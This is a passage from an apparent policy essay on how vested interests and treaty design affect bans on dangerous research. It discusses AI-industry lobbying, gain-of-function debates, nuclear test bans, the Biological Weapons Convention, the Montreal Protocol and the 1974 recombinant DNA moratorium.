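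The bargain only partly worked as a way to get the treaty approved. The laboratories accepted the ban when Clinton proposed it, but in 1999 their directors told senators that they could not guarantee the stewardship programme would work in the long run. The Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. The programme also drew objections abroad. India, which refused to sign, complained that the nuclear powers could go on improving their weapons in the laboratory. Paying a domestic group to support an agreement can thus make other countries less willing to join it.

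### Are virologists defending their jobs or public health?

Critics of gain-of-function research often accuse virologists of a conflict of interest. The bioethicist Nir Eyal makes this charge in *The Increasing Global Biosecurity Threat*, published on the Blog of the APA. He writes that societies usually leave decisions about dangerous experiments to the researchers who perform them, although their livelihoods depend on the work. He wants experts from other disciplines to help make these decisions. He also concedes that some of this research may help prevent pandemics, so the deaths a pandemic would cause are a reason both for and against it.

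The dispute resumed in July 2026, when the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for research it considered too dangerous to justify. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026), the field's professional association, replied that the policy's definitions were too broad and that stopping the research they covered would impede the country's response to future outbreaks. A year earlier, ASM (2025) had written on behalf of 40 organisations to protest against the suspension of dozens of grants under a related presidential order.

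The ASM has interests at stake. Its members depend on grants, and *More ASM propaganda*, a newsletter from Biosafety Now, which campaigns for tighter controls, notes that the society is also a large scientific publisher. The ASM fits Olson's account of how large groups organise. Its tens of thousands of members would be hard to organise around lobbying alone, but journals and conferences give them other reasons to belong. The society's chief strategy officer said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the United States should invest in safe facilities and training, an investment that would also bring money to ASM members, instead of risking a prohibition.

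The ASM may still be right. A vague definition could easily deter universities from useful work, particularly when the penalties are high, and microbiologists are well placed to notice this. But the ASM's statement is hard to check, because it doesn't name a project whose loss would weaken the response to an outbreak, or an experiment that the society would agree to stop. According to CIDRAP, the policy states that it does not ban the development of essential medical products, so much depends on how officials apply that exception.

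### AI companies in Washington

AI companies have spent heavily on politics in a short time. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Fortune (2026) reported that six large companies employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

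Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports the companies' lobbying filings for July to September. The chipmaker Nvidia spent $2.15 million, and the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI spent $2.11 million and $1.53 million. These add up to $5.79 million, but a watchdog group put the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to differences in how the companies account for their spending. Nvidia's share was less than a millionth of its market value of roughly $6 trillion, so companies with this much at stake can afford to lobby on almost any issue.

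Companies lobby for rules as well as against them, so the totals do not measure opposition to regulation. Anthropic lobbied on subjects including AI safety standards and export controls, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). OpenAI's subjects included antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors. Companies might need that protection to slow down together. A former government adviser quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) said the lobbying was as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support for the industry.

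Election spending shows the companies' divisions more clearly. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, opposes policies that it says "stifle innovation", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, a rival network, supports stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that one of Public First's groups had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

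By the November elections, Public First, which favors AI regulation, had spent more than $63 million, and its opponent, Leading the Future, had spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). An AI safety advocate was therefore wrong, at least about these two networks, when he told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Public First's donors may still be self-interested, since a company can gain from rules that its competitors find harder to meet.

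The effect of this spending is harder to measure. Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Its best-known success came in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million for him. The victory led OpenAI employees to protest and Brockman to withdraw a planned donation of $25 million.

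Other spending achieved even less. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then backed state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats who won by campaigning against the industry. This fits poorly with Olson's theory, because a large and scattered public made its anger felt. But the national swing towards Democrats was strong, and AI was only one of the issues in those races.

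Even unpopular companies can block a law. A federal bill has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a presidential veto, and a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Opponents can therefore block it with 41. Most of these contests concerned safety rules, state laws and data centres. A ban on the companies' most ambitious products would threaten far more of their income, and they would probably spend far more to stop it.

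### Telling interest from expertise

A government that dismissed everything an interested party told it would lose useful evidence, because people who profit from an activity often know most about it. In 1986, DuPont's modelling persuaded the company that CFC production should stop growing. Its atmospheric scientist was also the only industry member of the panel whose report later ended the company's resistance. DuPont's earlier doubts had respectable support too, since the National Academy of Sciences had cut its forecast of ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent in the early 1980s.

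It helps to check whether equally qualified people with less to gain agree. Bradbury had run Los Alamos but no longer depended on its budget. For gain-of-function research, the best witnesses may be microbiologists who understand the experiments but neither perform them nor campaign against them. Critics can have interests too, so funding disclosures help readers judge both sides. Eyal, for example, thanks the charitable funder Open Philanthropy for "related funding".

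Past forecasts are more informative, provided somebody tested them. DuPont said in 1979 that serious alternatives to CFCs would need ten years of research. It then stopped the research, so the delay that followed is weak evidence of whether the estimate was honest. The electronics firms provided a better test by replacing their CFCs without waiting for DuPont. Governments can ask users, competitors and foreign producers how hard a change would be before accepting an estimate from the firm that would lose sales.

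A group's response to a narrower rule can also help show whether it is acting from self-interest. If the ASM objects mainly to vague wording, it should be able to draft a definition that stops the most dangerous experiments and spares the rest. If it rejected every such definition, there would be more reason to suspect self-interest. Reviewers with no stake could test the claim itself by examining the suspended grants and judging how many were likely to produce a vaccine or a diagnostic test, and whether a safer method would have done as well.

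### What practitioners see

People who work on these risks in government do not see lobbying as the main obstacle to prevention. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people involved in governing AI or biotechnology, including officials from Britain, the United States, the European Commission and the United Nations. Most doubted that existing arrangements would cope with a catastrophe. The obstacles they described included short-term incentives, economic and strategic competition between countries, and that unlikely disasters tend to be no one's main job. One compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have no time for anything but the next problem.

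Funding prevention was a recurring difficulty. A health security specialist explained that finance ministries ask what return they will get from "preparedness", a word with no standard definition in budgeting. An epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because politicians treat each emergency as unpredictable. Several interviewees expected serious reform only after a disaster.

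Some of the study's interviews suggest how vested interests might block prevention, though its summary of obstacles does not mention them. Participants described policymakers who deferred too readily to technical experts, and scientists who were surprised that the public cared about gain-of-function research. An industry or profession whose judgement officials already trust may not need to lobby. One interviewee also warned that businesses might move to countries without safety rules, a threat they could use against any government acting alone.

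The researchers interviewed sixteen people, found partly through existing contacts, who cannot represent policymakers in general. Some worked for companies or campaign groups, and the interviews took place in 2019 and 2020, before the recent surge in AI lobbying. Researchers at the University of Cambridge do mention vested interests, saying that political systems give officials too little reason to think about long-term risks, especially where such interests are involved.

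### Ways past a blocking group

The simplest remedy is to compensate the group that loses. In the example, stopping the programme alone costs the industry $4.8 billion and saves everyone else $9.8 billion, so the public could pay the industry $5 billion and both would be better off. But the public may resent paying, and other firms may start something dangerous in the hope of being paid to stop. The group being compensated also has to believe that the money will keep coming. A laboratory that gives up testing, for example, cannot be sure that a future Congress will keep funding its simulations.

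Compensation can also win over foreign governments. In 1990, developing countries were reluctant to give up CFCs to solve a problem that richer countries had mostly caused, so the industrialised countries set up a fund to help them with the cost. Meanwhile, DuPont and other large producers avoided any obligation to license their new technology.

Substitutes can cost taxpayers less, because customers pay for them. They don't have to be ready before a ban, as the CFC case shows, but producers have to believe that a substitute is possible and that the ban is coming. Substitutes also work only when a safer product can provide what people want from the dangerous one. A household that wants a cold refrigerator doesn't care which chemical cools it, but a government that wants a weapon because it is so destructive will not accept a safer one.

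Sometimes a blocking group can be split. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend looking for firms that would gain from a rule and forming coalitions of "the green and the greedy". American CFC producers, for instance, wanted limits that would also bind their European competitors. AI companies are divided over safety rules, but they may unite against a proposal to ban what all of them are trying to build. Falkner (2005) also warns about relying on industry allies, because firms' control over the direction of new technology gives them influence over the rules.

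Outside pressure can change what a group stands to lose by resisting. In 1975, the consumer goods company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and others followed before any federal ban took effect. In 1988, three senators embarrassed DuPont by reminding it of its old promise to stop production if CFCs proved harmful. By then, the ozone hole had given campaigners a frightening picture. Polls and hacking incidents had a similar effect on AI politics in 2026. Such pressure is hardest to build before a danger has caused visible damage, and some catastrophes would be too late to prevent by then.

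## The record of international treaties

Governments have used treaties to ban germ weapons, nuclear tests and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. These bans show how states behave under a real prohibition, with no experimenter to enforce the rules. But the record is hard to interpret because nobody can observe what the same states would have done without the treaties.

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) looked for every quantitative evaluation of a treaty among more than two countries. They went through 24,096 records in 11 databases and found 224 studies (Hoffman, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Democracy Without Borders). They then pooled the results of the 82 better ones.

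Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The researchers found no measurable effect in the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security). Some treaties may have done harm. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, while the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty of the post-war decades, was associated with less.

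Outside trade and finance, the only design feature that seemed to make treaties more effective was enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's governing body. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. We would expect this result in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas in a stag hunt transparency alone should help. The review averages over treaties that address both kinds of problem, so it cannot show which remedy a particular ban needs.

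The result on enforcement also has a weakness that better statistics could not easily remove, because penalties were not assigned to treaties at random. Governments may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply. If so, their intentions could explain both the penalties and the good results. Failing to measure an effect also doesn't prove that a treaty did nothing, and Poirier and Hoffman themselves say that some treaties may lack enough rigorous studies.

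The same difficulty affects the review's most surprising result. Effects were largest when researchers measured them from signing, much smaller from ratification, and absent from the date the treaty took legal force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing change what officials regard as normal, and that this matters more than the treaty's legal force. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change. The improvement would then begin around the time of signing even if the treaty had no influence.

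### Would states have done it anyway?

In the early 1990s, several scholars of international law and politics reported that states usually complied with their treaties, although hardly anyone punished those that did not. Abram and Antonia Chayes, among others, argued that most breaches came from vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances. They wanted states to treat a breach as a problem to solve together, with clearer procedures, technical help and more openness.

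Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but dispute the conclusions drawn from it. States choose which treaties to make, and rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect members to break. The paper compares states to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier music, which does not show that rehearsals are useless.

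In their view, what matters is a treaty's depth of cooperation, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty needs little enforcement because a state gains little by breaking it. To show how quickly the need for enforcement grows as treaties deepen, they model two states that each charge a tariff of 100 per cent. If a treaty cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, each state can deter cheating by threatening to suspend the treaty for two periods. Deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the treaty's benefits, and beyond a cut of about 37 per cent, even a threat to retaliate for ever is too weak to deter cheating.

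Many American arms agreements with the Soviet Union were shallow by this measure. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers while the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those it had begun. The 1979 agreement would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Real cuts came only around the end of the Cold War. Downs and colleagues hesitate to credit those cuts to treaties without enforcement, because the political system that would have built the extra weapons was disappearing.

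In trade, by contrast, GATT's members strengthened enforcement as they made deeper commitments. Under the old system, an accused state could veto retaliation against it, and GATT authorised sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization, which took over in 1995, authorises retaliation unless every member objects. This may help explain why trade treaties do so well in the review by Hoffman and colleagues. But trade rules are also unusually easy to enforce, because members can punish a violator by withholding trade benefits in proportion to the offence. States cannot sensibly punish a dangerous experiment in the same way, since running a similar experiment in response would add to the danger.

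Oil tankers, which used to wash out their tanks at sea, are a more useful example for research bans. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil they could discharge, but many discharges were far above the limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that it would not mix with oil. An inspector could see whether a ship had the tanks, and a port could detain a ship without the right certificate. Each day in detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fine. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space.

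The new rule was easier to check than the old one because it covered equipment that the ship carried into every port, rather than an act that a crew could commit unseen on the open sea. The same reasoning supports aiming a research ban at a scarce machine or a rare type of laboratory.

Downs and colleagues chose these cases as counterexamples, so the cases do not show how often enforcement is necessary. They also concede that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. Still, their argument makes compliance figures much less informative about bans.

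### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty stop anyone?

Statisticians have worked hardest to solve this problem for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Its members, apart from five recognised nuclear powers, promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their nuclear facilities. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea is the only member to have withdrawn.

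Good behaviour by members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is weak evidence that the treaty works if the countries that wanted a bomb stayed outside. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes several kinds of country that might sign. One never wanted a bomb and joins for benefits such as help with nuclear power. Another wants a bomb but gives in to pressure from its allies, and inspectors then make a secret programme difficult. In a third, a new government regrets its predecessor's signature but fears that leaving would reveal its plans. The treaty restrains only the last two kinds, and both have good reason to pose as the first.

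Of 13 earlier statistical studies of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. None could fully separate the treaty's effect from countries' reasons for joining it. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu came closer in their 2016 article *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then compared members with non-members that looked similar on this and other measures. This was meant to avoid comparing countries that had little interest in the bomb with countries that had a great deal.

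Among states at high risk of seeking nuclear weapons, the estimated yearly chance of pursuing them is 6.65 per cent for states outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent for members. If those rates stayed constant for ten years, about half of the non-members would pursue them, compared with 11 per cent of the members. That would be a very large effect for a treaty that any member can leave.

The comparison can treat countries with quite different intentions as alike, because a government that secretly wants a bomb hides the evidence. There have also been few nuclear programmes, and historians disagree about when some of them began and ended. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences between countries would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question.

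The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may work partly by assuring its members that others will comply. Many countries would rather not have nuclear weapons as long as their neighbours have none, which makes their situation a stag hunt. *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) argues that members judge from the treaty's record whether others will obey, so years with few violations make them more likely to comply, and widespread cheating would make them more likely to cheat. The book finds support for this in Japan's changing interest in nuclear weapons and in data on other members' programmes.

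But violating the treaty can also bring penalties. Inspectors report to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can refer a violation to the UN Security Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how this led to sanctions on Iran after an opposition group exposed its secret nuclear work in 2002. In June 2025, Israel and the United States went further and bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Few bans on research could count on such enforcement.

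### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention has neither inspectors nor a reliable way to punish a violator. A member that suspects another of a violation can consult it or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto and Russia has one now.

The United States had already given up offensive biological weapons under President Nixon in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. Nixon's advisers considered the weapons unreliable in battle, and the country already had a nuclear arsenal to deter attack. It also did not want to show poorer states that biological weapons could be a cheap substitute for nuclear ones. The United States was therefore in something close to a harmony game, in which a state does best by cooperating whatever others do. This also explains why the Senate could approve a treaty without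 inspections.

The Soviet Union was one of the three states that kept the official documents of the Biological Weapons Convention, yet soon after signing the treaty it expanded its secret weapons programme, partly under the cover of a civilian drug organisation called Biopreparat. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth, but they learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

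The usual account is that Soviet leaders went ahead with biological weapons because they believed the Americans were secretly building them too. If so, this was a stag hunt without trust. It was a prisoner's dilemma if they would have built the weapons anyway to gain an advantage their rivals had given up. The treaty could not have helped in either case, because it gave Soviet leaders no way to check the United States and did not penalise their own programme. It may even have made secret work more attractive by persuading other countries to stop preparing for germ warfare.

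In 1992, after Yeltsin's admission, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to inspect one another's sites. Teams toured several civilian laboratories, but Russia never opened its military ones, and the visits had ended by the mid-1990s. This is the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

A wider effort failed in 2001 when, after more than six years of talks, the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have given the Biological Weapons Convention inspectors. According to Wasil and colleagues, one reason was concern about commercial secrets. American officials also doubted that the proposed visits would catch a determined cheat. In 2022 Russia became the first state to complain formally to the Security Council under the convention, accusing the United States of running military biological programmes in Ukraine. Only China supported its request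 for an investigation. Without trusted inspectors, the complaint procedure could not convincingly resolve an accusation, whether sincere or cynical.

Also in 2022, the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen it, including on verification. The group hoped to finish by the end of 2025 but could not agree, so the talks were to continue in 2026. The next full review of the convention is due by 2027. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how it would work. Software might help analyse evidence, but states would still have to provide access to their laboratories' data.

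Even modest additions are hard to agree on. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal analysis, argues that the convention already provides a basis for requiring companies to screen orders for custom-made DNA, and that members would only need to clarify this. But it predicts that they would struggle to reach consensus in the present political climate.

Judged by the three tests, the convention has a poor record with the states that mattered most in 1972. It met little American opposition because the United States had already ended its weapons programme, the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale, and it did not clearly change either country's programme. It could have had a larger effect on other states. Nearly 190 states have joined, few are suspected of having biological weapons, and almost none defends them in public. The convention may have helped create that taboo.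 But germ weapons are hard to control and could infect the army that used them, so many governments might have avoided them without a treaty.

### Two bans on nuclear tests

Nuclear test bans are the closest in this record to a ban on experiments between rivals, since a test explosion is an experiment that weapons designers learn from. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union voluntarily stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union started a long series of tests that it had prepared in advance, and the United States resumed testing two weeks later. In 1962 states carried out almost 180 nuclear explosions, most of them in the atmosphere.

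The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had hoped to ban every nuclear test, but they disagreed about inspections. An explosion in the open air spreads radioactive material that other countries can detect from far away. An underground explosion resembles a small earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet Union was willing to allow two or three visits a year, but the United States wanted at least seven. The 1963 treaty therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

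The treaty met opposition, particularly from American military chiefs and weapons designers. President Kennedy won over the chiefs by promising to run a vigorous programme of underground tests, fund the laboratories well and stay ready to resume testing in the air. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Kennedy's promises, like the later bargain with the weapons laboratories, made the ban acceptable by protecting weapons work that it might have ended.

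The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain kept their nuclear tests out of the atmosphere after signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, although some underground explosions leaked radioactive material across borders. France and China refused to sign, and continued testing in the open air until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Fallout from the superpowers' tests had been poisoning their own citizens as well as everyone else's, and weapon designers could learn much of what they wanted to know from underground tests, so there was little to gain from breaking the treaty.

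The 1961 breakdown suggests that each side would test in the air if it expected the other to do so. The 1963 treaty replaced a fragile halt with a clear rule that both sides could monitor from their own territory. This gave each side assurance about the other in what had become a stag hunt, and it probably ended fallout from superpower tests sooner than another informal halt would have. The treaty did far less to limit weapons research because it allowed underground tests, which account for about three-quarters of all nuclear tests in history.

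The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, however small, but it has never entered into force. It can do so only once 44 named states that had nuclear reactors in the 1990s have ratified it, which gives each of them a veto. In early 2026, nine ratifications were still missing. Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position.

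| State | Last acknowledged nuclear test before 2026 | Position on the 1996 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Russia (as the Soviet Union) | 1990 | Ratified in 2000, withdrew ratification in 2023 |
| Britain | 1991 | Ratified in 1998 |
| United States | 1992 | Signed, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 |
| France | 1996 | Ratified in 1998 |
| China | 1996 | Signed, not ratified |
| India | 1998 | Not signed |
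| Pakistan | 1998 | Not signed |
| North Korea | 2017 | Not signed |

States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, and only about ten in the following 29 years. The treaty's legal status explains little of this decline. China and the United States have stopped testing although they have not ratified the treaty, and so have India and Pakistan, which never signed it.

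The dates show the selection problem. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had stopped testing before negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, as the Cold War ended and budgets fell. France and China last tested in 1996 and then signed. A sceptic could say that the nuclear powers banned testing once they had learned what they needed from it.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because stopping nuclear tests for three decades is harder than stopping for a few years. Over those decades the nuclear powers built new missiles and quarrelled over Ukraine and Taiwan, and China greatly enlarged its arsenal. A new test would have helped at least some of their weapon designers. The treaty raised the political cost of being the first to resume, and it funded a monitoring network that no single government controls. The network is planned to have more than 300 stations,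 which detect vibrations in the ground, sea and air and sample the air for radioactive particles. It detected all six North Korean tests, including the first in 2006, which had a yield of less than a thousand tonnes of TNT.

The recent behaviour of the large powers looks like a stag hunt. Russian officials said in 2023 that Russia would not test unless the United States did. On 30 October 2025, President Trump announced that he had ordered the testing of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' programmes. His energy secretary said days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. President Putin then told his officials to draw up proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests. Each leader presented his move as a response to other countries. Such statements can be excuses, but a state that wanted to test regardless of its rivals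 could have done so at any time in the past thirty years.

In a stag hunt, suspicion can do as much damage as cheating. In February 2026, an American official told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly carried out a small nuclear test on 22 June 2020. China denied it. The organisation that runs the monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, but its stations cannot reliably identify the smallest explosions. The treaty provides for on-site inspections, which might settle such a dispute, but only once it is in force. Without inspections, each side has to decide whether to believe the other, which is how the halt in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 ended.

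That first halt lasted less than three years, while the current one has lasted for decades. One reason is better monitoring. Another is probably that the benefit of testing, b in the worked example, has fallen. In 1961 designers were still developing new kinds of weapons, but by the 1990s the major powers had proven designs and computers that could simulate much of an explosion. The United States, which had carried out over a thousand tests, also gained from a ban that stopped less experienced states from catching up.

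### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is the usual example of a global ban that worked. Every UN member state has joined, and members have eliminated about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers. It also shows that members of the same treaty can face different strategic incentives.

The United States as a whole was in a harmony game over CFCs, because limiting them was worthwhile even if no other country did so. In the late 1980s, the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts agreed at Montreal would cost the country about $21 billion over the long run. It put the benefits, mostly fewer deaths from skin cancer, at about $1,363 billion if the United States acted alone and $3,575 billion if the other signatories did their part. Such long-range estimates are uncertain, but the benefits of acting alone would exceed the cost even if they were only a fiftieth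 of the estimate. Resistance came from an industry that feared losing sales to foreign rivals, as the history of DuPont showed.

Such evidence led Downs and colleagues to treat the protocol as a shallow agreement. They cite Scott Barrett's conclusion that it may not have improved much on what states would have done separately, and another study that calls it perhaps "more symbolic" than a true case of cooperation. Most of the early emissions cuts came before the treaty was ratified.

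That judgement fits the 1987 agreement better than it fits what followed. Within five years, members had replaced the plan to halve CFCs with a complete phase-out and added other chemicals. The treaty also had to cover countries such as China and India, where demand for refrigerators was growing quickly. These countries had less to gain, since skin cancer is rarer among people with darker skin, and they could have stayed out as free riders.

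The Montreal Protocol changed the payoffs for countries deciding whether to join. Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, then stop selling to them, and could also refuse products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, the market outside shrank, which gave the remaining countries more reason to join. This is the tipping effect in Barrett's theory. The treaty's fund for developing countries also lowered their cost of joining. Because nearly every country joined, members rarely needed to use the trade measures.

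How much ozone the Montreal Protocol saved depends on what would have happened without it. In a simulation led by NASA scientists, two-thirds of the ozone layer disappeared by 2065 when the use of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3 per cent a year. This shows how much harm unlimited use would have done, but it exaggerates the treaty's effect, because the United States and other countries had good reasons to cut their use without a treaty. The treaty probably contributed most by bringing in reluctant countries and speeding up the phase-out.

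The Montreal Protocol also survived a serious breach. Members had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, since 2010. In 2018, scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the gas's concentration in the air was falling only half as fast as before 2012, and that someone was probably making it again. Scientists then used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 per cent of the extra emissions to eastern China. Some Chinese foam manufacturers admitted to campaigners that they used the gas because it was cheaper and worked better than the alternatives.

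China's government raided factories, prosecuted offenders and tightened its monitoring. Global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, and emissions from eastern China returned to roughly their earlier level. Other members did not have to impose sanctions. The case supports the Chayeses' view of breaches, because the main problem was the government's weak control over small firms. A government that had ordered the production itself might have reacted very differently to the evidence.

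Detection still took years, although conditions were unusually good. The gas spreads around the world, stays in the air for decades and has no large natural source, and scientists were already measuring it for other reasons. The harm came slowly enough for governments to correct the violation before it did lasting damage.

### Why these are not bans on civilian research

In each of these cases, governments restricted something other than open research by civilian scientists. The table shows the differences that matter most for a research ban.

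| Ban | Who did the forbidden work | How others could detect it | What the parties could do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Military programmes, often in secret | Defectors, accidents and spying | Rely on nuclear or conventional weapons |
| Nuclear test bans | Government weapons laboratories | Fallout, vibrations and radioactive gas | Test underground, and later use simulations |
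| Montreal Protocol | Chemical manufacturers and their customers | Samples of ordinary air | Use other chemicals |
| A ban on civilian research | Universities, companies and public laboratories | Publications and grant records, if the work is open | Use a safer method, if one answers the same question |

The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest treaty in subject, but it permits peaceful work, such as making a virus more transmissible in order to design a vaccine. Its failure to stop a secret military programme is therefore weak evidence about whether university scientists would obey a clear ban on an experiment. These scientists need grants, they publish under their own names, and their governments can prosecute them. The failure is much stronger evidence about what a state might do secretly while publicly accepting such a ban.

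The nuclear test bans are the closest precedent in form, and supporters of a pandemic test-ban treaty borrow their name. But these treaties restrained a few thousand government employees who already worked in secret. They had no right to publish, few private competitors and no patients waiting for the results. A ban on civilian experiments would affect many more people, and its supporters would have to answer the objection that slowing medical research would cause deaths.

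The 1996 treaty also came at a different stage, after half a century of testing, when the leading states already had reliable weapons and less need for further tests. A research ban would usually aim to prevent a discovery from being made. Some states might then feel that they were giving up an unknown advantage, and they would have no earlier experimental results to rely on. But no state would yet depend on the technology, and no laboratory would have built its budget around it.

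A single violation would also matter more under a ban on publishing methods for making pandemic viruses. After North Korea's nuclear tests, other states still had good reason to keep their own testing moratoria, and the ozone layer could recover from the illicit CFC-11. But nobody could take back a published method, and a treaty with a record as good as the Montreal Protocol's could still fail to stop someone from publishing one.

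## Restrictions on biological research

Biologists have halted dangerous work several times since 1974, sometimes before anyone forced them to. Most of the rules that followed are national laws or conditions of public funding, so they apply in fewer countries than a treaty would. But unlike the treaties on weapons and refrigerants, they restrict civilian scientists.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, asked him what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. Within two years, joining DNA from different organisms had become easy enough for many laboratories. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer experiments that would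 give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses.

The halt lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the halt with graded precautions. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and for riskier work researchers would use bacteria too weak to survive outside it. A few experiments remained off limits. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines that bound the institutions it funded.

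The halt had some opponents, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but argued at Asilomar for ending it. But scientists gave up little by complying, and many feared that politicians would impose worse restrictions. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did suspend the riskier experiments at its universities in 1976, while Congress considered more than a dozen bills and passed none.

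Compliance seems to have been very good. No breach of the 1974 halt is known, and violators could not have published their results without revealing the breach. A few researchers violated the guidelines. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without approval, and lost his department chairmanship and some federal grants.

It is much less clear that the halt prevented any harm. NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years, as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than Berg and his colleagues had feared, and human insulin made by bacteria went on sale in 1982. The halt probably made laboratories more careful and helped to dissuade Congress from legislating on the research. It did not restrain the Soviet Union, which was setting up Biopreparat in the same years, partly to use the new techniques in weapons.

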